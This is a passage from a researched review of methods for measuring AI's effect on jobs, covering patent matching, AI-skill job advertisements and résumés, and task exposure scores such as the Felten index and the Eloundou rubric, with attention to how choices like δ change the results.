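Some matches look sensible, such as a heart-imaging task paired with a patent for automated analysis of coronary scans, but others don't. The closest match for operators of computer-controlled machine tools pairs the task of updating machine programs with a patent for recording network changes in a blockchain ledger. The occupation still ranks among the 20 most affected.

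The bottom of the ranking is harder to accept. Proofreaders are among the 20 least affected occupations, along with pile-driver operators and butchers, yet correcting text is one of the things language models do best. Proofreaders may rank so low partly because the patents end in 2022. Another likely reason is that a general-purpose chatbot can proofread without anyone patenting a proofreading machine. Text matching works well for inventions with a stated purpose, such as reading heart scans, but may work much less well for general-purpose AI.

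To check their method, Septiandri and colleagues applied it to robot and software patents and compared the scores with US census data from 1980 to 2010. They controlled for education, industry and how easily employers could move the work abroad. Exposure to robots was associated with falls of 9 percent in employment and 4 percent in wages, and exposure to software with falls of 10 and 7 percent. Webb had found larger falls. These results suggest that patent text can identify jobs that later decline, at least for two older technologies. They don't show that AI will have the same effect, because even labour-saving technology can raise or lower the demand for workers (Liu and Papanikolaou 2025, *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*).

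RAND (2023), a US research organisation, built another patent-based measure and found that nearly all US occupations had some exposure to AI patents by 2020. A match with an AI patent therefore doesn't distinguish one job from most others, and only differences in the degree of exposure can help explain why one job changed and another didn't.

### What patents record and what they miss

Patents are useful because they are public and dated, and they describe inventions in enough detail for researchers to reclassify them when definitions change. Septiandri and colleagues prefer them to business surveys, in which managers may exaggerate or interpret the questions differently. Getting a patent takes more than answering a survey question, but firms may still have reasons to file for weak inventions. Fang and colleagues note a long-standing concern that government policy has inflated China's patent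 numbers.

The choice of patent office can also affect comparisons between countries. In the US patents that Hötte and colleagues studied, applicants from China accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of AI patents. Fang and colleagues counted patents from each country's own office and found that China had overtaken the United States in yearly AI patents. Fang and colleagues' data are more recent, which explains some of the gap, but inventors also tend to file in their home country. AI patents made up about the same share of all patents in the two countries.

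More fundamentally, most users of AI don't patent anything, so patent counts miss them. Inventors may also keep a method secret or release it for anyone to use instead of patenting it. *Identifying and Measuring Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD paper by Baruffaldi, van Beuzekom and colleagues (2020), tracks open-source software and scientific publications alongside patents. This gives a fuller picture of invention but still doesn't measure adoption.

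Patents are also slow to appear. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and researchers then have to classify it. USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, whose listing was updated in July 2026, still covers documents only up to 2023. Most of its applications therefore date from mid-2022 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT.

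## Job advertisements and résumés that mention AI skills

Patents miss firms that use AI without inventing it. Some of these firms hire people to build AI systems, such as a bank that wants its own fraud-detection model. Economists therefore count job advertisements that ask for AI skills, or search résumés for people who do this work. Both sources name the employer and carry dates, so researchers can follow a single firm over time. But they mainly record people who build AI systems, and most people who use AI don't build it.

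### How advertisements become a measure

Many of these studies use data from Lightcast, formerly called Burning Glass. Lightcast collects online job advertisements from more than 65,000 sources, according to *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note by two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board. It removes duplicates and tags each advertisement with the employer, place, occupation and skills requested.

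Researchers need a list of AI skills to classify advertisements. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) uses a main list of 33 entries, from "machine learning" and "speech recognition" to software packages such as Keras. An advertisement counts as an AI advertisement if it names any of them. The paper uses a broader list, which includes data science, only as a check because it might pick up ordinary IT work.

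Even the main list includes "predictive models", which could describe an actuary's spreadsheet as well as a neural network. Suppose an insurer posts 200 advertisements in a year. Four ask for machine learning, and another ten ask for predictive models but no other listed skill. The insurer's AI share is 7 percent if the list includes "predictive models" and 2 percent if it doesn't. If the insurer asks for machine learning in eight advertisements the next year and changes nothing else, its AI count rises by 29 percent on the longer list, from 14 to 18, and by 100 percent on the shorter one, from four to eight.

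*Measuring the demand for AI skills in the United Kingdom*, an OECD paper, uses a language-processing algorithm, not just keywords, to classify advertisements. But even a correct match may give little information about the job. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, found that advertisements often mention AI only in general terms, and that employers may do so to impress investors or applicants.

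Indeed Hiring Lab counts a firm as an AI adopter if it posts at least one advertisement that mentions AI in the period, so firms that advertise more are more likely to count. If every advertisement had a 1 percent chance of mentioning AI, a firm with 10 advertisements would have about a 10 percent chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 100 would have about a 63 percent chance. A study using this rule would find that adopters hire more people even if AI had no effect on hiring. Using the share of a firm's advertisements that mention AI avoids most of this problem.

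### Hiring at workplaces with tasks that suit AI

Acemoglu and colleagues used job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 to track both AI activity and overall hiring. They counted all of one firm's advertisements in one commuting zone (a group of counties that roughly form a local labour market) as one establishment, which was their unit of analysis. They left out the information sector and professional and business services because firms there sell AI, and the study was about firms that use it.

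A growing firm may hire more AI specialists and more of everyone else, so a simple comparison of the two would mislead. The study instead scored each establishment by the jobs it had advertised in 2010–12, before AI hiring took off:

exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the establishment's advertisements × the occupation's AI score)

If 70 percent of an office's advertisements are for claims analysts who score 0.8, and 30 percent are for receptionists who score 0.2, its exposure is 0.62. Acemoglu and colleagues then related this exposure to the change in advertisements between 2010–12 and 2016–18 at more than a million establishments. They repeated the analysis with three published sets of occupation scores: an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, Webb's patent index, and an index of suitability for machine learning (SML) by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock.

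With the Felten index, one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between finance and mining, was associated with 16 percent more growth in AI advertisements and a fall of about 14 percent in all other advertisements. The fall was 12 percent after controls for industry, firm size and area, and 5 percent in comparisons between establishments of the same firm. Exposed establishments also dropped some skill requirements from their non-AI jobs and added others.

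The timing fits an AI explanation. AI exposure had no clear link with non-AI hiring between 2010 and 2014, but was associated with a 12 percent fall in it between 2014 and 2018, when AI advertisements surged. Controlling for exposure to ordinary software made little difference.

Job advertisements measure hiring rather than the number of people employed. When Acemoglu and colleagues converted their hiring estimate into a change in employment, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI implied 7.2 percent fewer non-AI staff by 2018. The standard error was 4.7 percentage points, so the true effect could well be zero.

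They found no detectable effect on employment in whole industries up to 2016, or in whole occupations up to 2018. They also report no effect on occupations' wages, except in one estimate using the Felten index, where wages grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly for each standard deviation of exposure. They attribute the weak aggregate results to AI still being too small a part of the economy. The hiring estimates also only compare establishments with one another, so other establishments may have filled some of the jobs that exposed ones didn't.

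### Where the three indices disagreed

The result depended heavily on which index the exposure scores came from. The table shows the percentage change in advertisements associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. The adjusted columns control for industry, firm size and area.

| Index | AI ads | AI ads, adjusted | Other ads | Other ads, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | +16.0 | +9.2 | −13.8 | −11.9 |
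| Webb | +6.6 | +3.2 | −17.2 | −6.7 |
| SML | +3.8 | −2.2 | +7.0 | +2.1 |

The SML index gives high scores to sales and office jobs, where AI hiring was low. Once the study controlled for the share of such jobs, SML exposure was again associated with more AI advertisements, but it was never consistently associated with a fall in other hiring. For Webb's measure, the estimated fall in other hiring became a small rise when the study added the same control and made comparisons within firms.

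Acemoglu and colleagues gave the SML index less weight, partly because it predicted AI job advertisements less well than the other two indices. They also argued that it measures what machine learning might do in the future, while the other two measure what AI could already do. The first argument works only if AI advertisements are a good measure of AI use. A call centre that bought its AI from a supplier might post no AI advertisements, so an index that correctly rated it as exposed would appear to be wrong.

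A footnote in the same paper reports that establishments with more growth in AI advertisements also had more growth in other hiring. In the same dataset, greater exposure to AI was associated with less hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues take this to mean that other things, such as a firm's growth prospects, matter more for AI hiring than the tasks its workers do. The Felten score explains only about 2.6 percent of the variation in the growth of AI advertisements. The paper's negative estimate therefore applies to the small part of AI adoption that follows from a workplace's mix of tasks, and may not hold for the rest.

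### AI projects described in résumés

Résumés show that a firm employed AI specialists, not just that it advertised for them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024), Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson used both résumés and advertisements to measure AI investment at about a thousand firms. They found that firms that invested more in AI grew faster, brought out more new products and reorganised their workforces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) adds that the study found no measurable gain in productivity and no sign of automation.

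*AI Adoption and Firm Performance* (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern using advertisements alone. Firms that asked for more AI skills were larger and invested more, but were not consistently more productive. Both studies compare firms by the AI staff they had or wanted, so their results don't contradict the fall in hiring at exposed establishments. An early version of Babina's work found that firms with more cash, higher markups and more research spending invested more in AI, and such firms might have grown faster anyway.

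Hampole and colleagues went further and extracted what the specialists said they were building. They started with résumés from LinkedIn and flagged job descriptions that contained AI keywords. A language model then turned each description into specific uses, such as "assess credit risk" for an employee of JP Morgan. This produced more than a million uses from about 500,000 jobs. For public companies, they compared the wording of each use with O\*NET's task descriptions and counted the closest 5 percent of pairs as matches. A task's exposure in a given firm and year is

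share of the firm's AI uses that match the task × ln(1 + number of AI uses).

If a bank has 100 AI uses and 20 of them match the task of reviewing loan applications, the task's exposure is 0.2 × ln(101) = 0.92. At a smaller bank with 10 AI uses, 2 of which match, it is 0.2 × ln(11) = 0.48. Loan officers at the two banks can therefore have different exposure, whereas a single score for the whole occupation would treat them as equally exposed.

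To separate the effect of AI from that of being a successful firm, Hampole and colleagues adapted a method from Babina and colleagues. They predicted each firm's AI hiring from the growth in AI graduates at the universities where it usually recruited. A firm that had always hired from a university with a growing AI programme would find it easier to hire specialists. The method assumes that firms with ties to those universities had no other reason to grow faster.

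The results show why AI can replace work without much change in total employment. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a firm's AI uses matched a task, the firm later sought the related skills about 2 percent less often in its job advertisements. Each standard deviation increase in average exposure across an occupation's tasks reduced the occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. If the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could shift their time to the others, and each standard deviation increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5 percent.

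Firms that adopted AI also grew faster in sales, profits and employment. Within firms, employment in the highly paid jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. But those jobs were more common in the firms that grew, and their share of overall employment rose slightly. The estimated effect on these jobs therefore depends on whether a study measures employment within firms or across all of them.

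### Specialist occupations as a sign of local AI use

Bonfiglioli and colleagues needed a measure that went back to 2000 and covered every commuting zone on the US mainland. They started with 157 software titles that employers often ask for and kept 54 used for machine learning and data work, with help from computer scientists. They classed an occupation as "AI-related" if it often requires at least two of these titles and draws on training in computing, mathematics or a related field. The 19 occupations that met both criteria include data scientists and statisticians, but also web developers, network administrators and user support specialists, who help colleagues with everyday computer problems.

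The study measured an area's AI adoption over a decade as the rise in employment in these occupations divided by the area's total employment in 2000. An area that had 100,000 workers in 2000 and added 400 people in these occupations would score 0.004, the average. To exclude the effects of local booms, the study predicted adoption from each area's mix of industries in 1980 and the national growth of these occupations in each of 188 industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots used a similar approach.

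The estimates cover 722 commuting zones over 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. At the average level of adoption, employment as a share of the population grew by about 0.6 percentage points less over a decade than it would have with no adoption. The losses were largest among low-skilled and production workers, while employment rose among the best-paid tenth. Without the prediction step, the estimated effect was less than a sixth as large. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the smaller estimate to local booms, which raise both employment and the demand for computing staff.

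The study supports a claim about growth in computing jobs better than one about AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that older information technology had already spread by 2000, so later growth in these occupations mostly reflects AI. That is hard to accept for web developers and support staff, especially in the 2000s, when AI use was quite limited by the paper's own account. They found the same pattern when they counted only data scientists, which is their best defence. But places that hire data scientists probably hire other computing staff too, so the narrower count may still reflect the wider growth of the digital economy.

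The size of the effect is also in doubt. The 2024 version reports that the 19 occupations made up just over 0.2 percent of US employment in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the growth it reports for them in the average area, 0.4 percent of employment per decade. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang 2024) also compared US commuting zones and found that employment declined more where AI adoption was higher.

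### Are firms that hire specialists the firms that use AI?

An accounting firm can buy chatbot subscriptions for all its staff without advertising a single job, while the company that sells the chatbot may advertise for hundreds of machine-learning engineers. A count of job advertisements that mention AI skills would rank the seller far above the buyer, even if the buyer's staff used AI all day. Acemoglu and colleagues left out the sectors that supply AI, which removes many sellers but still misses the buyers. They acknowledge that their measure understates AI use where firms outsource it.

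Job advertisements and résumés could miss many firms that buy AI rather than develop it. Hampole and colleagues cite US survey data in which only 49 percent of intensive AI users did AI research and development in-house, although those firms had 77 percent of the group's employment. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, firms were about five times as likely to have trained existing staff to use AI as to have hired people trained in it.

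Despite this, Hampole and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between their résumé measure and AI use reported in the BTOS. The correlation compares groups of firms, defined by sector and size, and doesn't show that the two sources identify the same firms. Suppose the survey finds that 40 of 100 large banks and 4 of 100 small restaurants use AI, and résumés show that 40 of the banks and 4 of the restaurants employ an AI specialist. The two measures would match for both groups even if none of the firms with specialists used AI. The correlation therefore supports using résumés to compare sectors, but is weak support for using them to compare one bank with another.

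Other comparisons do match individual firms. The number of new AI résumés at a firm correlated at 0.67 with its AI advertisements in the same year, after controls for total employment and total advertisements. That correlation is fairly strong, though Hampole and colleagues used the same keywords to find both. The résumé measure correlated at only 0.36 with AI patents, also after controls, so either one accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the other. Firms that employ AI specialists are often not the ones that patent AI, and a study could reach different conclusions depending on whether it counted résumés or patents.

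Evidence from Britain also suggests that these measures identify different kinds of firms. The OECD study *Identifying and characterising AI adopters* (Calvino, Samek and colleagues, 2022) combined data from patents and other intellectual property, company websites, job advertisements and accounts. Firms that invented AI, firms with AI as their core business and firms looking for AI staff differed significantly from one another. Young adopters hired AI workers more intensively, so a measure based on hiring gives them extra weight.

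A job advertisement that asks for AI skills is decent evidence about the job it describes. Daly, Groes and Jensen (2024), in *Skill Demand versus Skill Use*, matched Danish job advertisements to survey answers from the people who got the jobs, and found that the advertised skills generally reflected the main skills those people used at work. A firm that hires somebody to do machine learning probably uses machine learning. A lack of such advertisements is much weaker evidence that a firm doesn't use AI, because the firm may have bought its AI, trained its own staff or filled its AI jobs years ago.

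### Before and after generative AI

Job advertisements and résumés probably worked better as proxies when most business AI was machine learning that firms trained on their own data. Hampole and colleagues argue that such projects typically needed in-house work, and their data largely exclude generative AI because they end in 2023. A firm can now give its staff a chatbot without employing anyone who knows how to train a model.

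Figures for 2025 are consistent with this. Liu and Webber report that 5.5 percent of firms posted an AI advertisement that year, while 10 percent of BTOS respondents said they used AI. The comparison probably understates the gap, because a firm counted as advertising if it posted one AI advertisement at any time in the year, while the survey covered only the previous two weeks. The survey question was also limited to AI used in producing goods or services. Reported use jumped when the Census Bureau changed the question in November 2025 to cover any business function.

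The gap is far wider for individual jobs. Only 1.6 percent of the advertisements in Liu and Webber's data listed AI skills, but 45.9 percent of workers used language models at work, according to a mid-2025 survey they cite.

The meaning of "AI skills" in job advertisements may be changing too. Liu and Webber cite research showing that these skills were once concentrated in computing and mathematical jobs, but that by 2024 employers asked for some in nearly a quarter of all occupations. If employers start asking marketing assistants to know how to use chatbots, keyword searches will count those advertisements the same way as ones for machine-learning engineers. A rise in the count could then mean that more firms are building AI, that more expect staff to use it, or just that more want to look modern.

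Liu and Webber used both proxies to test whether AI had reduced hiring between September 2023 and November 2025. For individual firms, they related the share of advertisements asking for AI skills to the total number of advertisements in later months. Firms with a higher AI share posted slightly more advertisements one month later, but the difference was gone after a year. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the largest estimate would imply only 0.13 percent more advertisements at the average AI share.

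This is good evidence that firms seeking AI specialists did not cut their overall recruitment. It doesn't cover firms that merely bought AI, so Liu and Webber also compared 72 industries by the share of firms that reported using AI in the BTOS. They again found no significant fall, though these estimates are much less precise. Six months later, an industry with ten percentage points more AI use had almost the same number of advertisements, with a margin of error ranging from about 4 percent fewer to 3 percent more. Both tests used total advertisements, so they could miss a fall in one occupation if firms hired more people in others.

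## Scoring which tasks AI could do

Job advertisements reveal little about workers whose employers buy AI instead of building it. Exposure scores cover those workers too, because researchers can score any occupation that has a written description, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. But every score depends on somebody's judgement of what AI could do, and the three best-known scores relied on different judges, who had different kinds of AI in mind.

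### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored how suitable work is for machine learning, which is software that improves at a task by finding patterns in data. They had people on a crowdsourcing platform rate 2,069 work activities from O\*NET against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One criterion was whether a task's inputs and results can be measured well enough for a machine to learn how they are linked. According to slides titled *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten people scored each activity. The researchers then averaged the activity scores into scores for tasks and occupations.

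The resulting occupation scores are close together. The average is 3.47, and half of occupations fall between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists have the lowest score (2.78), and concierges and mechanical drafters share the highest (3.90). Scores for individual tasks vary nearly three times as much, because most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks whose scores offset each other in the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would lead firms to redesign jobs more than to eliminate them.

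The narrow range matters when a study reports effects per standard deviation, because one standard deviation across occupations is only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. A slightly different set of raters could therefore move an occupation far up or down the ranking. The researchers also warned that the score covers only technical feasibility.

### Linking AI applications to human abilities

The index in Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, starts from abilities instead of tasks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been tracking progress in AI applications such as image recognition, translation and strategy games. The researchers chose ten of these applications and took the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe jobs, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. They asked gig workers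 how closely each application related to each ability, and turned the answers into numbers between 0 and 1.

An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten relatedness scores. The occupation's score is a weighted average of these sums:

score = sum of (A × prevalence × importance) / sum of (prevalence × importance)

O\*NET supplies the prevalence and importance of each ability in each job. For chief executives, oral comprehension scores 4.5 out of 5 for importance and 4.88 out of 7 for prevalence, which gives it a weight of 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0, so its weight is 0. If oral comprehension had an exposure of 6 and static strength an exposure of 1, a job that used only these two abilities, equally weighted, would score 3.5. If oral comprehension had three times the weight, the job would score (3 × 6 + 1) / 4 = 4.75.

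Dividing by the sum of the weights stops jobs from scoring highly just because they need many abilities. Before this step, surgeons had the third-highest total and physicists the fourth. But surgeons need a wide range of physical and sensory abilities as well as cognitive ones, so AI relates to a smaller share of their work than of physicists' work.

The formula doesn't measure how good AI is. The relatedness score between translation and oral comprehension is the same whether translation software is poor or excellent, so the index can't rise as AI improves. After ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans updated the index in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), keeping the relatedness scores for language modelling and dropping the other nine applications. Telemarketers ranked as the most exposed occupation. The researchers pointed out that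 a language model might give telemarketers useful prompts during a call or replace them, and that "exposure" covers both.

### The Eloundou rubric

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) returned to scoring tasks, this time for language models. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their raters put each O\*NET task or activity into one of four classes.

| Class | Raters' judgement | Credit |
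|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A language model could not halve the time the task takes at equal quality | 0 |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone could halve the time | 1 |
| E2, exposure with added software | A chatbot alone could not, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that could | δ |
| E3, exposure with vision | A model that could also read and create images would save significant time | δ |

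An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' credits, where δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the credit for a task that AI could speed up only with extra software. Eloundou and colleagues reported results for δ = 0, 1/2 and 1, and used 1/2 as their main version. They gave partial credit because firms would have to invest in the extra software before they saw any benefit, but nothing in their data supported 1/2 over other values. They also called the 50 percent time-saving threshold "somewhat arbitrary", said it made the raters' job easier, and guessed that real savings would be smaller than the raters estimated.

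The E2 class is broad. One example given to raters is an allergist prescribing medication, which goes in E2 because a model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, though a doctor would still have to decide. Another is negotiating a contract, where the imagined software would take in each side's point of view and resolve the dispute, provided everyone involved agreed to use it.

The researchers labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and annotators experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately labelled every task. Tasks that O\*NET calls "core" usually counted twice as much as supplementary ones, but the main scores ignored how important each task was to the job. The researchers admitted that this produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

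### What δ does to a score

Take an invented museum registrar who has four tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Write catalogue entries from curators' notes | 30% | E1 |
| Search the museum's loan records for past damage | 30% | E2 |
| Describe the condition of objects from photographs | 15% | E3 |
| Pack and unpack objects | 25% | E0 |

The registrar's score is 0.30 + 0.45δ, which is 0.30 if δ = 0, 0.525 if δ = 1/2 and 0.75 if δ = 1. Measured by time, a chatbot alone could speed up 30 percent of the registrar's work, and a chatbot with the right software could speed up 75 percent. The middle score, 0.525, is not the share of work that AI could speed up in any situation.

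This is a problem for the best-known results. Eloundou and colleagues reported that about 19 percent of US workers were in jobs with at least half their tasks exposed. They gave half credit to tasks that required added software or vision. Based on human ratings, the share was 3 percent for a language model alone and up to 49 percent with added software and vision.

Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the 2023 scores for more values of δ, using GPT-4's labels and US employment in 2021. They counted the workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 and found 5.5 million at δ = 0, 36.2 million at δ = 1/2 and 74.1 million at δ = 1. Changing only δ raised the share of workers in these occupations from about 4 percent to 57 percent.

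The count changes so much because GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in E2 or E3 and only 13.5 percent in E1. The cut-off makes the effect larger. The registrar's score crosses 0.5 when δ reaches about 0.44, and the count then includes every registrar in the country. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.75 moves enough occupations past the cut-off to add 51 million workers.

### Why data can't settle δ

E2 covers tasks that AI could speed up only with software that did not exist when the raters made their judgements. If nobody uses AI for an E2 task, that may be because nobody has built the software yet, which is what the label assumes. If somebody has since built it, the task belongs in E1 and is no longer weighted by δ. Neither observation shows how much weight the task should have had. A researcher who wants to describe current exposure has good reason to set δ to 0, while one who wants an upper limit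 on what language models could eventually speed up should set it to 1.

Researchers could instead choose the δ that makes the scores best match recorded AI use, but the best value depends on whose labels they use. In Mouchel and colleagues' figures, the 2023 scores correlate most strongly with Claude use at δ = 0.5, while two versions of their own index do so at 0 and 0.25. The comparison is also partly circular, because E2 tasks meet the usage measure's cut-off of 0.5 only when δ is at least 0.5, as it was in the 2023 scores.

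Evidence becomes relevant once the user of a score picks a date. For example, data on software development and prices would help forecast how many E2 tasks will have working software by 2028. But the forecast would probably differ from one kind of task to another, and a single δ can't reflect those differences.

### Re-scoring the tasks in 2026

In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues published new scores for all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET, using seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from six developers in place of GPT-4. Raters in 2023 had to assume a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year. Under the updated rubric, raters assume a chatbot that can browse the web, plan and work in office software, but has no access to a company's internal systems.

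The study varied two choices. The first was whether the models received evidence. In one set of runs, each model saw up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts, and facts about the workplace, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion. The model also had to split the task into steps and base its label on the step that took most of the time. In the other set, the models saw only the task, the occupation and the rubric. Comparing the two sets shows the combined effect of the passages, the workplace facts and the instructions, but not the effect of each.

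The other choice was to calibrate the index by weighting the seven models so that their combined scores came as close as possible to recorded Claude use. About 92 percent of tasks had no recorded use, so the best fit came from the models that gave the lowest scores. Qwen3, which gave the lowest scores of the seven, received 51 percent of the weight, and two other models received none. The combined scores were still well above recorded use, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component.

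When the models had evidence, they put between 12 and 24 percent of tasks in E2 and E3, far fewer than GPT-4 had. Six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. Whether the new index shows more or less exposure than the 2023 scores therefore depends on δ. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that scored above 0.5.

| δ | 2023 scores | New index with evidence | New index with evidence and calibration |
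|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new index is less sensitive to δ because it has fewer tasks in the classes that δ affects. But its models, rubric and instructions all differ from those used for the 2023 scores, so a difference between the index and those scores doesn't show that what AI can do has changed.

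These choices also affect who a programme for exposed workers would help. Under the 2023 scores, 4.7 percent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. With evidence and calibration, that share falls to 0.5 percent, while the share among the highest-paid fifth rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. Claude's users mostly do office and computer work, so calibration favours models that give low scores to other jobs, whether or not AI could help there. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for measuring capability.

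Their index also has weaknesses. The models used for scoring are fairly small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and may underrate the larger systems being scored. News coverage of AI deals mostly with office work, which could lower the scores of manual jobs. No outside group of people has checked the labels. For example, nobody has asked general paediatricians whether their 2023 score of 0.48 or their calibrated score of 0.05 is more accurate.

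### From "exposed" to "at risk"

Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their scores. They called exposure "a proxy for potential economic impact" and did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. They did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and they wrote that a high score does not necessarily mean AI could fully automate the tasks. They also acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that much of the analysis would be invalid if jobs are more than a list of separate tasks.

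These warnings often disappear when others use the scores. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced the 2023 scores through later work by universities, AI companies, research organisations and governments. Policymakers now rely on the scores to decide which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, questions the scores were not designed to answer. A 2026 study by Heck and colleagues cites two later papers that used the scores but not the original paper, so its readers would have to follow the citations in one of those papers to reach the original caveats.

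Researchers have also applied the scores to other countries and to companies. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbots in Denmark, but could include only jobs with a clear match between the American and international classifications. Serôdio used them to study employment and pay in Britain, and had to assume that British jobs involve the same tasks as their American equivalents. *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025), by the original team, applies them to companies.

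Much of the misreading of exposure scores comes from small changes in wording. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, defines exposure indicators as estimates of how far AI can "substitute for humans in specific tasks", whereas the Eloundou raters judged whether a worker with AI could finish faster. The brief later warns that exposure measures are not predictions of job losses, but a reader who stops at the definition could easily take them that way. Even Lund and colleagues, who criticise this kind of shift in meaning, describe the scores as designed to show whether GPT-4 can perform valuable tasks.

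*Heartland has less to fear from AI*, a think-tank report from Heartland Forward, similarly introduces the Felten index in a discussion of "potential job losses" and the need to evaluate likely dislocation. But Felten and colleagues designed the index to be neutral about whether AI replaces workers or helps them, so a low score for a region could mean that its workers have less to fear from AI or less to gain from it.

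### Ranks and levels

Misreading the levels would matter less if the scores were only meant to rank occupations. That is a reasonable defence of the Felten index, which has no natural unit and which its creators describe as a measure of relative exposure. The same defence is harder to apply to the Eloundou scores, because that paper's most quoted findings are levels, including the estimate that 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

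The evidence supports ranks more than levels. Mouchel and colleagues compared every version of their index with Claude use across 756 occupations, keeping δ at one-half.

| Version | Average task score | Workers above 0.5 (millions) | Rank correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 scores | 0.35 | 36.2 | 0.70 |
| New, no evidence | 0.47 | 69.0 | 0.69 |
| New, no evidence, calibrated | 0.38 | 49.9 | 0.69 |
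| New, evidence | 0.31 | 39.0 | 0.70 |
| New, evidence, calibrated | 0.26 | 30.1 | 0.70 |

The number of exposed workers more than doubles between the lowest and highest versions, while the rank correlation barely changes. Giving the same seven models evidence and stricter instructions lowered the uncalibrated count by 30 million workers. Any of these versions would support a claim that office jobs are more exposed than manual jobs, but a claim about how many million workers are exposed would depend on the version used.

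Ranks are not completely reliable either. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the calibrated index is above 0.9 when δ is one-half or more, but only 0.54 when δ = 0. The 2023 paper contains an early sign of this problem. Human raters and GPT-4 each put only about 15 percent of tasks in E1, the category for direct exposure, but they often chose different tasks. They agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance, and the correlation between their labels was just 0.22.

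A high correlation across all occupations can also hide large changes at the top of the ranking, where policy tends to focus. The Felten index for language models correlates at 0.98 with the original version, yet only four occupations appear in the top 20 of both. Genetic counsellors and actuaries dropped out, and university teachers of literature, law and philosophy took many of the places.

Rankings differ much more between different research teams' scores. Animal scientists have the second-lowest suitability for machine learning, but human raters using the Eloundou rubric put them among the five most exposed occupations. The ILO brief reports that higher-paid occupations tend to score higher on the Felten index (a correlation of 0.54 with wages) and the Eloundou rubric (0.42), but slightly lower on suitability for machine learning (−0.07). The scores differ partly because the raters had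 different technologies in mind. Studies that use different scores, all called "AI exposure", may therefore disagree about whether AI mainly affects well-paid or badly paid workers before they use any data on jobs.

A correct ranking would have been enough for Humlum and Vestergaard, who needed only a list of occupations to follow, but it isn't enough for every purpose. A regression also uses the distances between scores, so a compressed scale can give the wrong coefficient even if every occupation is ranked correctly. Ratios are even more sensitive to the scale. On the 2023 scores, average exposure is 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth of US workers and 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth. On the calibrated index, the figures are 0.42 and 0.09. The gap is about the same, but the highest-paid fifth is 2.8 times as exposed as the lowest-paid fifth on the first measure and 4.9 times on the second.

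## Whether exposure scores are stable and specific to AI

Researchers who agree on a rubric and on the value of δ still have to choose who rates the tasks, and many now use a language model. If models rate the tasks differently, a study's conclusion may depend on which model the researchers chose. High-scoring jobs are mostly office jobs, so even a score that every model agreed on may mainly measure how much a job involves reading, writing and computers, rather than its exposure to AI in particular.

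### One rubric, several models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the Eloundou rubric and identical task descriptions to the language models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57 percent.

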